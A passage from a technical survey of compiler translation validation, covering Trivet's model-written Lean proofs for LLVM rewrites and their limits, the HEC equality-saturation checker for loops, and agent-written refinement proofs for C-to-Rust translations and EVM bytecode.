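For a new InstCombine rule, a cost of $1.47 and a wait of about ten minutes are negligible, because LLVM will apply the rule for years. But in the 2021 run on SQLite, LLVM's passes changed functions 12,200 times. Even if Trivet supported all of that code, proving every change at these rates would cost about $18,000 and take more than three months on one machine, unless many proofs ran in parallel.

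### The loop that never runs

The one rewrite that Trivet could not settle replaces a loop with a multiplication. The loop starts with 0 and adds x n times, and the target returns x·n. For ordinary numbers, the two always agree, even if the sum wraps around. Bhat and colleagues had used the same optimization as an example for Lean-MLIR. Their statement to prove, that starting from c and adding δ n times gives n·δ + c, is true but does not include poison.

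The rewrite is wrong when n is 0 and x is poison. The loop never runs, so the source returns 0 without using x, but the target multiplies x by 0, which gives poison. Applying `freeze` to x before the multiplication would make the rewrite correct. Trivet's model used up its five attempts in about five minutes without finding the counterexample. It did refute the open-width versions of all seven wrong loop rewrites, presumably including this one, so another run might have succeeded.

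### What Trivet can't check

Trivet handles only integer instructions. It doesn't support memory, floating-point numbers or undef. If neither function has a loop, each must be a single basic block. If the source has a loop, it must have exactly three blocks (one before the loop, the loop body, and one after), and the target must have no loop. This covers optimizations that replace a loop with a formula, but not vectorization, where the target also has a loop. Trivet could not have checked any of the 31 loops that Alive2 left undecided for Taneja and colleagues, since those loops work on arrays.

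A better model would not be enough to handle more complicated loops. Every cycle in a program needs its own invariant, so the set of holes depends on how the blocks are connected, and Trivet's program for preparing proofs supports only one arrangement.

The proofs also depend on Lean-MLIR's description of LLVM IR, and a mistake there could make a wrong rewrite provable. The original description left out the `nsw` and `nuw` flags and treated poison and immediate undefined behaviour as the same thing. Liao and colleagues had to separate the two and add preconditions, several bit-counting operations and support for multiple blocks. The exhaustive tests up to 8 bits predate these changes. Users must also trust the program that writes the theorem and the translation from LLVM IR to MLIR.

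### Rules for whole loops

*HEC* (Yin, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about loops, so it needs neither invariants nor unrolling. It is built on equality saturation, a method that collects equivalent versions of a program until no rule produces a new one. It stores these versions in an e-graph, a data structure that groups equivalent expressions and stores shared parts only once. If the source and the target end up in the same group, they are equivalent.

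HEC has 62 fixed rules for arithmetic and logic, such as replacing a << b with a·2^b. Loop transformations need rules specific to each case, because the rule for unrolling a loop twice differs from the one for unrolling it eight times. HEC looks for loops that fit a known pattern, checks the pattern's conditions with Z3, and then creates a rule for those loops.

Suppose the source loop runs from 0 up to 101 in steps of 1. The target runs from 0 up to 100 in steps of 2, with two copies of the body, and then runs the body once more for the last element. HEC checks that the second body is two copies of the first and that the numbers of iterations match:

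101 = 50 · 2 + 1.

It never has to follow the 101 iterations one by one, and the same condition works for a loop whose length is unknown.

Yin and colleagues used HEC on the output of MLIR's optimizer and found two kinds of error. In one example, a loop runs from m + 10 up to 2m, so if m is 5, the range is 15 up to 10 and the loop shouldn't run at all. After the optimizer unrolled it, the part that handles leftover elements ran once anyway. In the other example, one loop copied the first element of an array into all the others, and a second loop then added 1 to each copy. The optimizer merged the loops, so each copy included the 1 added to its neighbour, and the values rose by 1 from one element to the next.

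HEC took less than a minute for most checks of unrolling and of tiling, which splits a loop into smaller blocks. Nested unrolling took longer, up to 380 seconds in the main results, because it makes the code much larger. For changes to arithmetic and logic alone, HEC checked a 108,012-line test in 38 minutes.

HEC suits compilers that apply known loop transformations, but it is less suited to a language model that rewrites code freely. For example, it has no rule that replaces repeated subtraction with division. When HEC runs out of rules, it reports that the programs are not equivalent. This verdict is inconclusive because HEC may only be missing a rule. HEC also checks for equal outputs rather than refinement, and its developers assume that its rules are correct.

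### Proofs about memory and whole programs

Model-written proofs can cover memory too. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) presents R2C2, a tool that checks Rust programs that a language model has translated from C. R2C2 compiles both programs to LLVM IR, and agents then write a Rocq proof that the Rust version refines the C version.

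In one example, a C function copies an array, sorts the copy and looks for two equal neighbours. The Rust version keeps its copy in a `Vec`, which holds a pointer to the data, a length and a capacity. The two programs therefore arrange memory differently and call different library functions. R2C2 relates both arrangements to the same abstract list of numbers. It describes each library function by its effect on the list, so both calls to `sort` have the same effect. The agent can then compare the two loops without tracking every byte.

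Kim and colleagues tested R2C2 on translations of 519 C programs. It proved 486 correct for executions of any length, found three wrong, and left 30 undecided. Two earlier tools, one of them a bounded checker, produced no counterexamples for those three. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a check took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. The programs come from a benchmark suite, but Kim and colleagues also tried the method on a small image compression library that reads and writes files. The descriptions of the library functions become part of the trusted base. The model of LLVM IR leaves out undef, so R2C2 has to remove it from the compiled code first.

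R2C2 validates translations rather than optimizations, but it checks the same relation on the same intermediate language. Proofs about optimizations might be easier, because the source and target usually lay out memory the same way.

Larger programs take much longer. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) had agents prove that the compiled code of 35 contracts on the Ethereum blockchain matches a readable specification. This removes the need to trust the compiler, and in two cases the work on the specification exposed a known compiler bug. For each of the nine contracts with detailed records, work on the specification took one to five hours and the proofs then took 6 to 35 hours. Agents completed four of the nine without help after the first prompt.

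These proofs have a larger trusted base than Trivet's. Lean's kernel can't handle some calculations on long byte arrays, so Lean compiles them, runs them outside the kernel, and accepts the results as axioms. Such a proof would violate Trivet's rule about axioms.

A proof about one program also has to change when the program does. After an edit to one contract's source, an agent repaired the proof in less than two hours, compared with 18 hours for the original. That may be acceptable for a contract that controls a lot of money and nobody can modify once it is on the blockchain. For software that developers rebuild many times a day, proving the compiler once may take less work, even though Paraskevopoulou's agent needed 96 hours to prove a single pass of CertiCoq.
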